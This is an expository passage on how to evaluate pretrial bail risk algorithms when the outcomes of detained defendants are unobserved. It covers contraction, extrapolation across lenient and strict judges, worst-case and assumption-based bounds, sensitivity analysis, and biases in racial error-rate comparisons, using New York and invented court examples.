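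The researchers first looked at which additional defendants the stricter judges detained. The second most lenient group of judges detained 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group. All of these extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants by predicted risk, but only 33.2% did. (The slice has to be wider than 6.6% because the most lenient judges had already detained nearly half of it.) The rest were defendants with lower predicted risk, whom the judges detained while releasing riskier people. The stricter groups showed the same pattern.

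The researchers next used contraction, which takes the defendants released by the most lenient group of judges and detains some of them, riskiest first, according to predicted risk. The table labels this method "by score" and shows changes from that group's results. The outcome is missed court dates, as in the researchers' simulation of a full re-ranking.

| Compared with the most lenient group | Extra detentions (points) | Fall in missed court dates |
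|---|---|---|
| Second group, judges' own choices | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| Second group, by score, same detentions | 6.6 | 20.1% |
| Second group, by score, same fall | 2.8 | 9.9% |
| Average of four groups, judges' own choices | 13.0 | 18.7% |
| Average of four groups, by score, same detentions | 13.0 | 32.9% |
| Average of four groups, by score, same fall | 6.3 | 18.7% |

Averaged over the four stricter groups, detaining by score needed only 48.2% as many extra detentions to produce the same fall, or produced a 75.8% larger fall with the same number of extra detentions. The advantage was smaller against the strictest judges than against the second group, though still large. The judges did better than random detention, but the comparison with the score suggests they could have done much better.

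Contraction also resembles a policy a court could adopt, in which judges get a warning whenever they are about to release someone above a certain predicted risk. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that, if judges obeyed every warning, a threshold of 39.7% would raise the detention rate by 2.9 percentage points and cut missed court dates by 11.8%. That estimate uses only recorded outcomes, unlike the re-ranking simulation's estimate of a 42% cut in the jail population. But the policy can only add people to jail, so it provides no evidence for a court that wants to jail fewer people.

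### Why an AUC of 0.707 was no answer

The New York algorithm had an AUC of 0.707 among released defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this figure does not show whether the algorithm could improve on the judges, though many evaluations would report nothing more.

AUC measures how well an algorithm ranks released defendants against one another, not whether its choices would be better than the judges' choices. Suppose a court releases half of its defendants. An algorithm with an AUC barely above 0.5 can improve on judges who release people by tossing a coin, but even one with a very high AUC can't improve on judges who already release exactly the safer half. The AUC could be 0.707 in either court. Contraction compares the algorithm's choices with the judges' choices directly.

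### Whether lenient judges read people better

Lenient judges have already screened the group left after contraction, so their skill, rather than the score, may explain its low misconduct rate. Suppose that half of the defendants at some high score show signs of trouble in the courtroom, and that these defendants have a 70% chance of misconduct while the others have a 30% chance. If lenient judges notice the signs and detain everyone who shows them, the people they release at that score have a misconduct rate of 30%. If strict judges miss the signs and detain people for irrelevant reasons, the people they release at the same score have a rate of 50%. Contraction would then make the score look good because it started with a group from which skilled judges had already removed the riskiest defendants.

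Kleinberg and colleagues reply with a calibration check. They trained a model only on people whom the most lenient group had released, then used it to predict missed court dates among people whom each stricter group had released. If the lenient judges were unusually good at judging defendants, the predictions would be too low for the stricter judges' defendants. In this example, the model would predict 30% and the true rate would be 50%. In the New York data, the predicted and actual rates were close in all four stricter groups, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

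They also used the fact that the same judge releases more people in some courtrooms and months than in others. They expected that, if judges used unrecorded information well, released defendants would do better than predicted from their records when and where the judge was more lenient. The opposite is just as plausible, because a judge who becomes more lenient releases people with worse signs. The estimate was close to zero, which fits neither expectation.

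The check also gives some support to same-score imputation. Suppose lenient judges release 60 of every 100 people at some score, strict judges release 40, and 40% of each released group commit misconduct. That is 24 cases among the lenient judges' releases and 16 among the strict judges'. The extra 20 people account for the other 8 cases, also a rate of 40%. So the people whom only lenient judges release have the same misconduct rate as those whom strict judges release, as imputation assumes.

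This support is limited because a moderate gap would be hard to see. If the extra 20 people had a rate of 50%, the lenient judges' overall rate would rise only from 40% to 43%. The check also doesn't cover the 40 people in every 100 whom even the lenient judges detain.

### A judge who releases everyone

To estimate the misconduct rate for all defendants, including those who were detained, Arnold and colleagues imagine a judge who releases everybody. If cases were assigned to judges nearly at random, the misconduct rate among this judge's defendants would be the rate for the whole population. No such judge exists, so they plot each real judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fit a line or curve through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

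In an invented example, a strict judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16.25% of those released commit misconduct. A lenient judge releases 90%, and the rate is 16.67%. A straight line through these two points reaches 17.1% at full release, or 171 people in 1,000. The 900 people released by the lenient judge account for 150 of them, so about 21 of the 100 people that judge held would have committed misconduct.

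The researchers had data on 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges from November 2008 to November 2013. They counted either a missed court date or a new arrest before the end of the case as misconduct and made separate estimates for white and Black defendants.

| Estimated misconduct rate if everyone were released | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants only, no correction | 26.6% | 33.2% |
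| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| Local linear curve | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Model in which judges differ in skill | 39.1% | 44.1% |

The researchers prefer the estimate from the local linear curve, which gives more weight to judges near the end of the plot. It puts the misconduct rate 8 percentage points above the released-only figure for white defendants and more than 10 points above it for Black defendants. Among white defendants, 76.7% were released and 26.6% of those committed misconduct. By a rough calculation with the error formula, an overall rate of 34.6% then implies that about 61% of detained white defendants would have committed misconduct if released. For Black defendants, the figure is about 67%.

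Those rates are more than twice the released defendants' rates, but the gap does not measure the error of same-score imputation, because detained people have longer records on average and a risk score already takes that into account. The estimates show how far released-only figures understate misconduct among all defendants, but not how much of the difference would remain between detained and released people with the same score.

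### Two-thirds of the release gap

Arnold and colleagues wanted to know the overall misconduct rates so they could measure discrimination. New York's judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, but some of that gap could reflect a real difference in misconduct. The researchers therefore define disparate impact as the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would have the same outcome if released. Nobody can observe that outcome for defendants who were detained.

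The overall misconduct rates solve this problem, as a rough calculation from the published averages shows. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants, and 73.4% of those released committed no misconduct, so 56.3% of all white defendants were released and committed no misconduct. If 34.6% of all white defendants would commit misconduct if released, 65.4% would not. The judges therefore released 56.3 / 65.4, or 86%, of the white defendants who would have committed no misconduct.

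| Share released, New York (rough calculation) | White | Black | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants who would not commit misconduct | 86.1% | 82.3% | 3.8 |
| Defendants who would commit misconduct | 59.0% | 52.9% | 6.0 |

Weighting the two gaps by the sizes of the two groups gives 4.7 points, out of a total release gap of 7.2. The full analysis, which also adjusts for differences between courtrooms and periods, gives a disparate impact of 4.2 points out of a gap of 6.8, or 62%, which the researchers round to two-thirds. The straight line and the quadratic curve both give 5.4 points, or 79%.

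Judges can have a disparate impact on this measure without reacting to race itself. A judge who gives a lot of weight to old arrests, for example, will release fewer Black defendants than equally risky white ones if the police arrest Black people more readily. Label bias would make the true disparate impact larger than 4.2 points if the police are more likely to rearrest Black defendants for the same behaviour. The result was similar, though, when the researchers counted only missed court dates.

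### How much rests on the extrapolation

The first table shows how much the estimates depend on the shape of the curve. For white defendants they range from 31.9% to 39.1%, though all the curves are fitted to the same judges' records. Most judges are far from releasing everyone, so each estimate comes from extending a curve beyond the data to the point where all defendants are released.

Arnold and colleagues checked the method by extrapolating predicted misconduct instead of actual misconduct. They based the predictions on recorded facts, so they could calculate them for detained defendants too and knew the true averages. The extrapolated curves came close to those averages, though the confidence interval for white defendants narrowly missed the true value. This supports the method for risk that can be predicted from the recorded facts. But if judges detain the riskiest defendants based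 on unrecorded things they see in the courtroom, actual misconduct rates could rise more steeply near full release than the predicted rates do.

Comparing judges provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain. Judges almost always deny bail in cases such as murder, kidnapping and arson, but these make up only about 0.8% of the sample, so they can move the average by less than one percentage point. A larger number of defendants probably have little chance of release before any judge, and estimates for them depend entirely on the curve.

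The finding of discrimination is more robust than the rates it is based on. With the white rate at 34.6%, the Black rate would have to be 51.6% for the disparate impact to disappear. That racial gap of 17 points would be nearly twice the researchers' largest estimate.

### Judges who rank defendants differently

Many studies that compare judges assume that all judges rank defendants alike, so that a lenient judge would release anyone a strict judge releases. Judges don't rank defendants this way in practice. In New York, judges with similar release rates had noticeably different misconduct rates among the people they released, which Arnold and colleagues take as a sign that some judges are more skilled than others.

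Contraction and the extrapolation can both work without identical rankings. Contraction requires that, at each level of predicted risk, the defendants released by lenient and strict judges be equally risky on average. The extrapolation requires a stable relation between leniency and skill. In a simple model from Arnold and colleagues, a straight line gives the right answer if lenient and strict judges are equally skilled on average, and a quadratic curve does if skill changes steadily with leniency.

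*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of how badly such comparisons can go wrong, using judges who decide whether people were negligent. One judge finds 59% of people liable, including 95% of the negligent and only 5% of the careful. Another finds 51% liable, including 55% of the negligent and 45% of the careful, which is little better than chance. A third is in between.

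Suppose these were bail judges, with detention in place of liability and misconduct in place of negligence. The strictest judge would release 41% of defendants, and 7% of those released would commit misconduct. The most lenient would release 49%, and 55% of those released would commit misconduct. The true misconduct rate in this population is 60%, but a straight line through the three judges' rates passes 100% misconduct before the release rate reaches 60%. The example shows why it matters whether the strict judges are also the skilled ones. Real judges are unlikely to follow so neat a pattern, and in New York the misconduct rate rises gently with leniency.

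*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides some evidence on this from a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool. The most skilled judges there were spread evenly across the range of release rates. If New York is similar, both methods are fairly safe to use.

### What judges' unrecorded information is worth

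The same comparisons can show whether judges' unrecorded information helps them. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This "predicted judge" reflects how judges usually treat people with a given record, but has no data on anyone's manner in court. If judges learned useful things in the courtroom, their actual decisions should be better than the algorithm's.

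The researchers started with the defendants released by the most lenient group of judges and simulated detaining more of them, in the order judges would probably have detained them. This matched the 9.9% fall in missed court dates under the second most lenient group, but raised the detention rate by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for the actual judges. Versions built from a single judge's cases also did better than the actual judges, so averaging many judges' opinions doesn't fully explain the result. On the whole, then, whatever influenced New York judges beyond the recorded information made their decisions less accurate.

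Angelova and colleagues asked the same question about judges who already had a tool's recommendation and could override it. For each judge, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the tool had made the decisions at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the evaluator finds the score below which 80% of defendants fall and estimates the misconduct rate for everyone below it, including those the judge detained. The evaluator does this by extrapolating across judges, as in New York, but only among defendants below the cut-off. Because the release rate is held fixed, a judge isn't counted as making mistakes just for preferring to release more people.

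They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding it at random. Across all judges, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The results were similar when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for a range of outcomes among the remaining defendants.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They also did better than a model that predicted their own decisions, which suggests that they were using useful information missing from the data. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, while the less skilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The less skilled judges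 were more likely to detain low-risk people just after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

The assumption behind same-score imputation roughly holds for judges who add only noise and fails for skilled judges, so an evaluator would have to know which kind of judge made the decisions.

Rambachan and Ludwig used a test that is easier for judges to pass. They asked whether any unrecorded information could justify a judge's decisions, given what the judge could care about. If a judge predicts risk accurately and detains people above some level of it, the people detained must be riskier, on average, than the people released. This must be true even when the detained people come from one recorded risk group and the released people from another. Suppose that 45% of the people a judge released from the riskiest tenth missed court,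 while the lenient judges' records show that at most 30% of those held from the safest tenth could have done so. No single cut-off fits both facts, whatever the judge learned in court.

Among the 25 New York judges with the most cases, at least 20% failed this test. These judges responded too little to differences in risk, most clearly in their decisions about defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk. No judge failed when the test covered only defendants in the middle of the range.

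The test allows judges to treat people differently by race, age or the seriousness of the charge, but it assumes that other facts matter only through their effect on risk. A judge who is reluctant to jail a parent of small children, and who learns about the children in court, could fail the test without making a prediction mistake. The share of judges who failed ranged from 20% to 32%, depending on which characteristics the test allowed judges to consider apart from risk. It was at least 64% when misconduct included rearrest as well as missed court dates.

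The 20% and the 90% are compatible because Rambachan and Ludwig count only judges whose decisions no cut-off can explain, while Angelova and colleagues count every judge who does worse than a tool. Replacing the judges who fail Rambachan and Ludwig's test with a formula isn't always an improvement. In their worst-case comparison, a formula did no better than these judges, or did worse, over a wide middle range of assumptions about how harmful needless detention is.

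### When several judges give an exact answer

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* examines what can be established in general when several decision-makers determine which outcomes are recorded. It treats the judge's identity as what economists call an instrument, something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Judges must differ in whom they release, their assignment must be unrelated to defendants' unrecorded traits, and they must affect the recorded outcome only through release. Random assignment of cases does much to meet these conditions.

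The paper proves that they are not enough to pin down the misconduct rate. An exact answer needs one more condition, roughly that the unrecorded facts which change how much judges differ in their decisions have no relation to misconduct. Then, for people with the same recorded facts X,

P(Y\* = 1 | X) = Cov(D × Y\*, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

where Z is the judge, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities move together. With two judges this reduces to the difference in misconduct divided by the difference in releases. The invented lenient judge released 100 more people than the strict one and had 20 more cases, so the formula gives 20 / 100, or 20%, for all 1,000 defendants.

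That makes 200 people who would commit misconduct. Of these, 150 are known, so the other 50 are among the 100 people the lenient judge held. The straight line gave 21. Both calculations use the same four numbers, but the line assumes that misconduct among released people keeps rising at the same pace, while the formula assumes that the people on whom the two judges disagree are typical of everyone. The records give no reason to prefer either assumption.

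The extra condition holds if the recorded facts contain everything that predicts misconduct, in which case imputation would have worked anyway. It also holds if the unrecorded facts that influence judges are unrelated to the ones that influence defendants. Finally, it holds even when judges have real insight, provided they all respond to unrecorded facts in the same way. For example, a hostile manner might lower the chance of release by ten points before strict and lenient judges alike. Angelova and colleagues found that some judges use such facts well and most use them badly, so a uniform response is hard to believe. The paper itself calls the condition too strong for many real settings.

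The exact formula can also be unstable when the judges' release rates are close together. In the invented pair, a chance error of 15 cases in the difference of 20 would change the answer from 20% to 5% or 35%. The paper's experiments used 10,459 real loans and ten simulated loan officers, who based their decisions partly on a fact hidden from the models. A model trained to do well across the whole range of possible misconduct rates was more accurate than one trained on the exact formula, even when the simulation met the condition that makes the formula correct.

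## Reporting a range when outcomes are missing

Imputation and comparisons between judges both produce a single estimate that depends on an assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved if released. An evaluator can instead report the lowest and highest values that fit the records. Without any assumption about detained defendants, this range is often too wide to support many conclusions. Adding assumptions narrows it, and readers can see each assumption and reject those they find implausible.

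### The widest range

A group's true misconduct rate is r × p1 + (1 − r) × p0, where r is the share released, p1 is the released people's rate, and p0 is the rate the detained people would have had if released. Nobody knows p0, but it must be between 0 and 1. The group's rate is therefore at least r × p1, if no detained person would have committed misconduct, and at most r × p1 + (1 − r), if all of them would have. The width of this range is 1 − r, the share detained.

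Economists call these worst-case bounds and usually credit them to Charles Manski, who worked on them starting in 1989. The invented court detained 26% of its defendants, so its range for the overall misconduct rate is 26 percentage points wide.

| Invented court | Lowest value | Detained people who would commit misconduct | Highest value | Detained people who would commit misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
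| Misconduct rate, whole court | 11.9% | None | 37.9% | All 260 |
| Misconduct rate, high band | 16% | None of the 120 in the band | 76% | All 120 in the band |
| True positive rate | 12.4% | All 140 unflagged, no flagged | 63.6% | All 120 flagged, no unflagged |
| False positive rate | 6.3% | All 120 flagged, no unflagged | 22.7% | All 140 unflagged, no flagged |
| AUC | 0.47 | All 50 in the low band, nobody else | 0.81 | Everybody outside the low band |

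The error rates take more care than the misconduct rate. A would-be offender among the detained people in the high band raises the true positive rate, since the tool flagged that person. A would-be offender in another band lowers it. The extremes therefore come from opposite assumptions about the two groups:

lowest true positive rate = 32 / (119 + 140) = 12.4%

highest true positive rate = (32 + 120) / (119 + 120) = 63.6%

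The same two arrangements give the ends of the range for the false positive rate, 168 / 741 and 48 / 761. The records alone can't rule out the worst case for the tool, in which it flags 12.4% of the people who would commit misconduct and 22.7% of those who would not. In that case, a judge would do better to flag people at random.

The worst figures from each row can't all be true of the same court. For example, the overall misconduct rate is 37.9% only if all 260 detained people would have committed misconduct had they been released. The true positive rate is then 152 / 379, or 40.1%, which is far from both ends of its range.

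The rates for released people alone equal the rates for all defendants under opposite assumptions. The true positive rate is 26.9% if no detained person would commit misconduct, and the false positive rate is 7.7% if all of them would.

In New York, judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court. If all defendants had been released, the share missing court would have been between about 11% and 38%, even with half a million cases. Both ends of this range are estimates, so sampling error adds to the uncertainty.

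Worst-case bounds are still useful for some questions because their width depends on how many detained people a plan would release. A plan that only detains more people has no missing outcomes. If the invented tool detained as many people as the judges did, it would release 80 people they had held, so total misconduct would be between 87 and 167 cases. That range includes the judges' total of 119, so it doesn't show whether the tool or the judges did better.

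### Adding a limit that readers can dispute

Suppose an evaluator assumes that in each band, the detained people's misconduct rate would have been between half and one and a half times the released people's rate. In the high band, between 20% and 60% of the 120 detained people, or 24 to 72 people, would then have committed misconduct. The misconduct rate for the whole band would be between 28% (56 of 200) and 52% (104 of 200).

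| Invented court | No assumption | Between half and one and a half times the released rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low band | 9% to 19% | 9.5% to 10.5% |
| Medium band | 14% to 44% | 17% to 23% |
| High band | 16% to 76% | 28% to 52% |
| Whole court | 11.9% to 37.9% | 15.5% to 22.6% |
| True positive rate | 12.4% to 63.6% | 31.5% to 51.4% |
| False positive rate | 6.3% to 22.7% | 12.0% to 17.5% |

The ranges for the three bands no longer overlap, so the tool ranks the bands correctly for any true rates within these limits. The predicted rate of 40% for the high band could still be 12 points too high or too low.

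With this limit, total misconduct is between about 93 and 104 cases if the tool detains as many people as the judges did, clearly below the judges' 119. If the tool detains only the high band, the total is between about 99 and 122, so that plan could lead to more or less misconduct than the judges' decisions did.

It is easier to judge whether "one and a half times" is generous by working out what the ratio implies about judges' detention decisions. By Bayes' rule, p0 / p1 equals the odds that judges detain a would-be offender in the band, divided by the odds that they detain anyone in the band. At the upper limit, judges detain 72 of the high band's 104 would-be offenders (69%) and 48 of its other 96 people (50%), so they detect some risk that the score misses, but not much.

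At the lower limit, judges detain 43% of the would-be offenders and 67% of the others, which is worse than choosing at random. That could happen if bail depended mostly on the charge. An evaluator who finds it implausible can raise the lower limit to 1, which narrows the high band's range to 40% to 52%.

### Where the limits can come from

Rambachan and colleagues build a general method out of this idea. For people with the same recorded facts, the researcher states a lower and an upper limit on the gap between the detained and released people's rates, p0 − p1, and the true rate lies between

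released rate + detained share × lower limit

and

released rate + detained share × upper limit

Setting both limits on the gap to zero gives imputation, while setting them to −p1 and 1 − p1 gives the worst-case bounds. Useful limits lie between these extremes and can differ for every combination of recorded facts. For a true positive rate, the computer has to search for the set of gaps that produces each end of the range. In the invented court, the gaps for flagged people are at one limit and those for unflagged people are at the other.

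One way to set the limits is to use a ratio, such as assuming that the detained people's rate is between half and one and a half times the released people's rate. The upper limit may be too low for low-risk groups. In the invented low band, where the released people's rate is 10%, the limit is only 15%, yet a judge who jailed someone with a clean record may have had a very good reason, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

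Random assignment of judges can limit the possible misconduct rate without any guess about what detained people would have done. The lenient judge from the invented pair releases 900 of 1,000 people, of whom 150 commit misconduct. If all 1,000 had been released, the rate would be between 15%, if none of the other 100 committed misconduct, and 25%, if all of them did. The strict judge's 800 releases and 130 cases give a range of 13% to 33%. If the two caseloads are alike, the true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 15% and 25%. The two single estimates from the same records, 17.1% from the straight line and 20% from the exact formula, both fall within that range.

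The strict judge added nothing here, but a less skilled judge could. Suppose a third judge releases 850 people and 165 of them commit misconduct. That judge's range is 16.5% to 31.5%, which raises the lower end for everybody to 16.5%. With dozens of judges, though, the highest lower end is partly due to chance, so a range built this way tends to be too narrow unless the evaluator corrects for it.

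Limits can also come from a substitute outcome that is related to the missing one and recorded for everyone. For example, a lender may know whether rejected applicants defaulted on a credit card elsewhere. The method assumes that the substitute matches the true outcome as often among rejected applicants as among accepted ones. Suppose the two match for 90% of accepted applicants, and 5% of rejected applicants defaulted on a card. Then between 5% and 15% of rejected applicants would have defaulted on the loan. The rate is 15% if the 10% whose outcomes differ would all have defaulted only on the loan, which adds them to the 5% who defaulted on a card. The rate is 5% if every card defaulter would have repaid the loan, because the other half of the mismatches would then be people who would have defaulted only on the loan.

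A court's closest equivalent might be arrests after the case ends, because many detained people are free again by then. But time in jail may have changed how they behave.

### Personal loans in Australia

Rambachan and colleagues tried the method on 372,346 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third ended in a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months.

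The researchers assumed that applicants without a loan were at least as likely to default as similar applicants with one, and varied how much more likely they could be. If they were equally likely to default, a standard credit score had an AUC of 0.637. If they could be up to one and a half times as likely, which is a moderate allowance, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575, which is poor, to 0.705, which is fairly good.

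They then compared applicants above and below the median income. The score's mean squared error (the average squared distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1) was 0.169 for the lower-income half and 0.136 for the higher-income half. Both errors are oddly large, since predicting 2% for every loan would give an error of about 0.02. The comparison between the halves therefore matters more than the levels. The ranges for the two halves first overlap once the analysis allows applicants without loans to be 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants with loans.

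The researchers call this the breakdown level. Below it, the score is less accurate for poorer applicants whatever the missing outcomes are. Above it, the records are consistent with no difference, or even with a difference in the other direction. The small gap in AUC between the same two groups, 0.616 against 0.603, disappears much sooner, with the ranges already overlapping almost completely at 1.25.

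For the invented court, each plan's breakdown level is its break-even rate divided by its imputed rate. This is 32 / 11, or 2.9, for the plan that keeps the number of detained people the same, and 32 / 23, or 1.4, for the plan that detains only the high band.

The choice of limits also affects decisions about individuals. Rambachan and colleagues built a cautious credit score that predicts the top of each applicant's range, assuming that applicants without loans could default at up to twice the rate of similar applicants with loans. The top of the range rises most for types of applicants who seldom got loans, because more of their outcomes are missing. If the bank lent only to the safest third, the cautious and standard scores would lead to different decisions on 10.1% of all applications.

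### How much of the New York gain survives

Kleinberg and colleagues applied a similar test to their New York simulation, in which an algorithm's ranking replaced the judges' decisions. At each level of predicted risk, they kept the predicted rate for defendants up to the share that the most lenient fifth of judges released. They assigned a higher rate only to defendants the simulation released beyond that share, rather than applying the worst case to everyone the judges had detained.

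In an invented example, suppose that at a predicted risk of 20%, the lenient judges release 85 of every 100 people and the algorithm would release all 100. Of the 85 released, 17 miss court. If the other 15 would all miss court too, the total is 32 instead of the predicted 20.

| Assumed risk of people released beyond the lenient judges' share | Missed court dates, as a share of all defendants, with as many people detained as under the judges | Share detained, with as many missed court dates as under the judges |
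|---|---|---|
| Same as predicted | 8.5% | 15% |
| 1.5 times as high | 8.7% | 16% |
| Twice as high | 8.9% | 17% |
| Three times as high | 9.3% | 19% |
| All would miss court | 10.5% | 23% |
| Judges' actual decisions | 11.3% | 26% |

The gain shrinks slowly at first as the assumed risk rises. If defendants beyond the share that lenient judges release were three times as risky as predicted, the algorithm would still cut missed court dates by about 18%.

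Under the most extreme assumption, Kleinberg and colleagues report that the algorithm keeps 58.3% of its original reduction in missed court dates and 44.2% of its reduction in detention. These percentages don't match the rates printed beside them. A fall from 11.34% to 10.49% is a cut of 7.5%, not the stated 14.4%, and the fall in detention is about 11%, not 18.5%. Calculated from those rates, only about 30% and 27% of the original gains would remain. The algorithm outperforms the judges either way, but by much less if the rates are correct.

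That last test makes the very harsh assumption that lenient judges never detain anyone who would have come to court. In other ways it is milder than Manski's. The most lenient judges detain about 17% of defendants and all judges together about 26%, so roughly a third of detained defendants still get their predicted rates. The evidence for those rates is the calibration check between lenient and strict judges, which could have missed a moderate gap.

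Like contraction, the test requires judges to have similar caseloads. It also assumes, as the original simulation did, that judges would always follow the algorithm.

### Supposing a hidden trait

The limits so far apply to the outcomes of detained people. The older form of sensitivity analysis starts earlier, with a yes-or-no trait that the judge might have seen but the records lack. The analyst chooses how common the trait is, how much it affects the judge's decision, and how much it affects the defendant's conduct under each possible decision, and then tries many combinations of these values.

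Suppose that half of the people in the invented high band have a trait that triples both the odds of detention and the odds of misconduct. Given the recorded figures, judges must then have detained about 73% of the people with the trait and 47% of the others, so 61% of detained people and 34% of released people have the trait. The misconduct rate would be 47% for detained people and 40% for released people, and the band's true rate would be 44%.

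A hidden trait that strongly affects both the judge and the defendant moves the band by only 4 points. The gang tattoos moved it by 12 points because no judge released anyone who had them. Reaching the top of the 28% to 52% range requires a trait like that, or several ordinary ones together.

Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, applied sensitivity analysis to 165,055 cases of nonviolent offences in a large US city. They compared setting bail with releasing defendants without payment, rather than comparing detention with release. Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of these missed court, compared with 9% of those who had bail set.

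Their method treats the hidden trait as a matter of degree and lets its influence vary between groups with different predicted risk. It starts from loose prior beliefs about the strength of the trait, rather than fixed limits, and produces a band of likely results. The standard estimate, which ignores hidden traits, was too low for policies that release nearly everyone and too high for policies that set bail for nearly everyone. The bands widened as a policy moved away from what the judges were already doing. Some policies still released more people than the judges did and had fewer missed court dates.

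The researchers tested this by creating artificial outcomes for the real defendants, so that they knew the true results, and then hiding most of the recorded facts. The analyst could see only a defendant's age in one version, age and gender in another, and age, gender and the number of earlier missed court dates in a third. The bands contained the true results in all three. An older method that let the trait double or triple the odds often missed the true results, and its range stayed about as wide however much was hidden. A fixed rule such as "up to double the odds" can therefore give a range that is too wide for one dataset and too narrow for another.

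Jung, Shroff and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation*, a later version of the same work, admit that "there is no free lunch". No dataset can show how much hidden influence there is. Their model allows more of it when risk groups are smaller, and they settled on 1,000 cases per group after trying the artificial data. Choosing a group size therefore also limits hidden influence, though less visibly than choosing a ratio.

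*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* expresses the choice as a single number, the correlation between the unrecorded influences on the judge's decision and those on the defendant's risk. One such influence might be how long the defendant has lived in the community. Setting the correlation to zero restores the missing-at-random assumption, and the analyst can report how the results change as it moves away from zero.

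### Facts from outside the records

Sometimes a figure from another source rules out part of the range. Suppose a reliable source shows that 20% of the invented court's defendants, or 200 people, would commit misconduct if released. Of these, 119 are known, so the other 81 must be among the detained. They may all be in the high band or all outside it, which puts the true positive rate between 16% and 56.5%. On its own, the known total helps only a little. Combined with the limit that keeps the detained defendants' rate between half and one and a half times the released rate, it narrows the range for the true positive rate from 31.5–51.4% to 39–51%.

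Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, used national statistics to constrain a model of breast cancer risk. Their data cover 54,746 British women aged 45 or younger, about half of whom had a mammogram within ten years. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 3% of the women who had a mammogram. The researchers required the model to produce an overall rate of 2%, based on the national statistics.

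Without that requirement, the model's estimated cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts what doctors know. Few women have a mammogram before 50 unless something is wrong, so the youngest women tested were unusually likely to have cancer, and the model generalized from them to all women their age. With the known total imposed, the model could no longer predict cancer in a large share of the untested young women, and its estimated risk rose with age.

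The researchers also assumed that certain facts, such as a woman's height, affect whether she has a mammogram only through her risk of cancer. They could then use how testing varied with those facts to fit the model. Such facts are harder to find for bail, since judges may respond to a serious charge or to small children at home for reasons other than risk.

The total misconduct rate is also hard to obtain for pretrial defendants. Public health agencies measure how common a disease is, but nobody measures how often detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The closest substitute is the extrapolation across New York's judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, which gave estimates from 31.9% to 39.1% for white defendants. Treating one of these estimates as known reintroduces the missing-outcome problem, so entering the whole range is safer.

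### Who chooses the limits

Evaluators usually choose the limits, and they may also have built the tool or want a court to adopt it. In the invented court, an evaluator who favours detaining only the high band could allow detained people to be up to 1.3 times as risky as released people and correctly report that the plan beats the judges under every assumption considered. An opponent could allow up to 1.5 times and correctly report that the benefit is unproven.

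Publishing the breakdown level makes this harder, because readers can compare it with their own evidence. The New York extrapolation implies that detained white defendants would have committed misconduct at about 2.3 times the rate of released white defendants, though the ratio is probably smaller among people with the same score. At the British lender that accepted nearly everyone, the corresponding ratio between applicants who would normally have been rejected and those who would normally have been accepted was about 1.5, also before matching on score.

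By these figures, a conclusion that fails at a ratio of 1.4 is fragile, and one that holds up to 2.9 is fairly safe. The calibration check on New York's judges suggests a ratio near 1, but only for people whom some judges would release. Limits should be wider for the defendants whom every judge detains, a difference that a single ratio for a whole court doesn't show.

A judge or legislator given a range must also decide which value in it to act on, a choice that a single number would seem to settle. The middle of the range is no more likely than its ends without a further argument. Rambachan and colleagues derive the decision rule whose worst possible result is least bad. It uses a weighted average of the two ends of a person's range, with weights that depend on the harms and benefits of each decision. A court most concerned about harm done by people it releases would treat defendants in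 the high band as if their risk were near 52%, while one most concerned about jailing people who would have behaved would treat it as near 28%.

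## Error rates compared between racial groups

The usual fairness test for a risk tool compares its error rates between racial groups. In both groups, those rates depend partly on what detained defendants would have done if released, which is unknown. If judges detain one group more readily than the other, the missing outcomes can create a gap in error rates, hide one or reverse it.

### Two groups with the same risk

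Suppose two hypothetical groups, A and B, have 1,000 defendants each. In each group, the tool flags a high band of 200 people, 40% of whom would commit misconduct if released, and puts the other 800 in a low band, where 10% would. Judges release everyone in the low band. From the high band, they release 150 randomly chosen people in group A but only 50 in group B.

The tool treats the two groups identically. In each group, 120 people in the high band and 720 in the low band would commit no misconduct, so the true false positive rate is 120 / 840, or 14.3%. An evaluator who uses only released defendants gets

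group A: 90 / (90 + 720) = 11.1%

group B: 30 / (30 + 720) = 4.0%

The tool seems to wrongly flag members of group A almost three times as often as members of group B, but the judges' detention decisions caused the whole difference. The judges detained more of group B's high band, which removed 90 wrongly flagged people from the test, compared with 30 in group A. As a result, the tool appears to favour the group that the judges treated more harshly.

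The true positive rates are distorted too, at 42.9% and 20% instead of 50% in both groups. Calibration is not distorted. In both groups, 40% of the released people whom the tool flagged committed misconduct, so a test that compared only this figure would correctly find no difference. Same-score imputation also gives the correct false positive rate, 14.3% in both groups, because the judges chose whom to release at random within the band.

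### A gap that imputation hides

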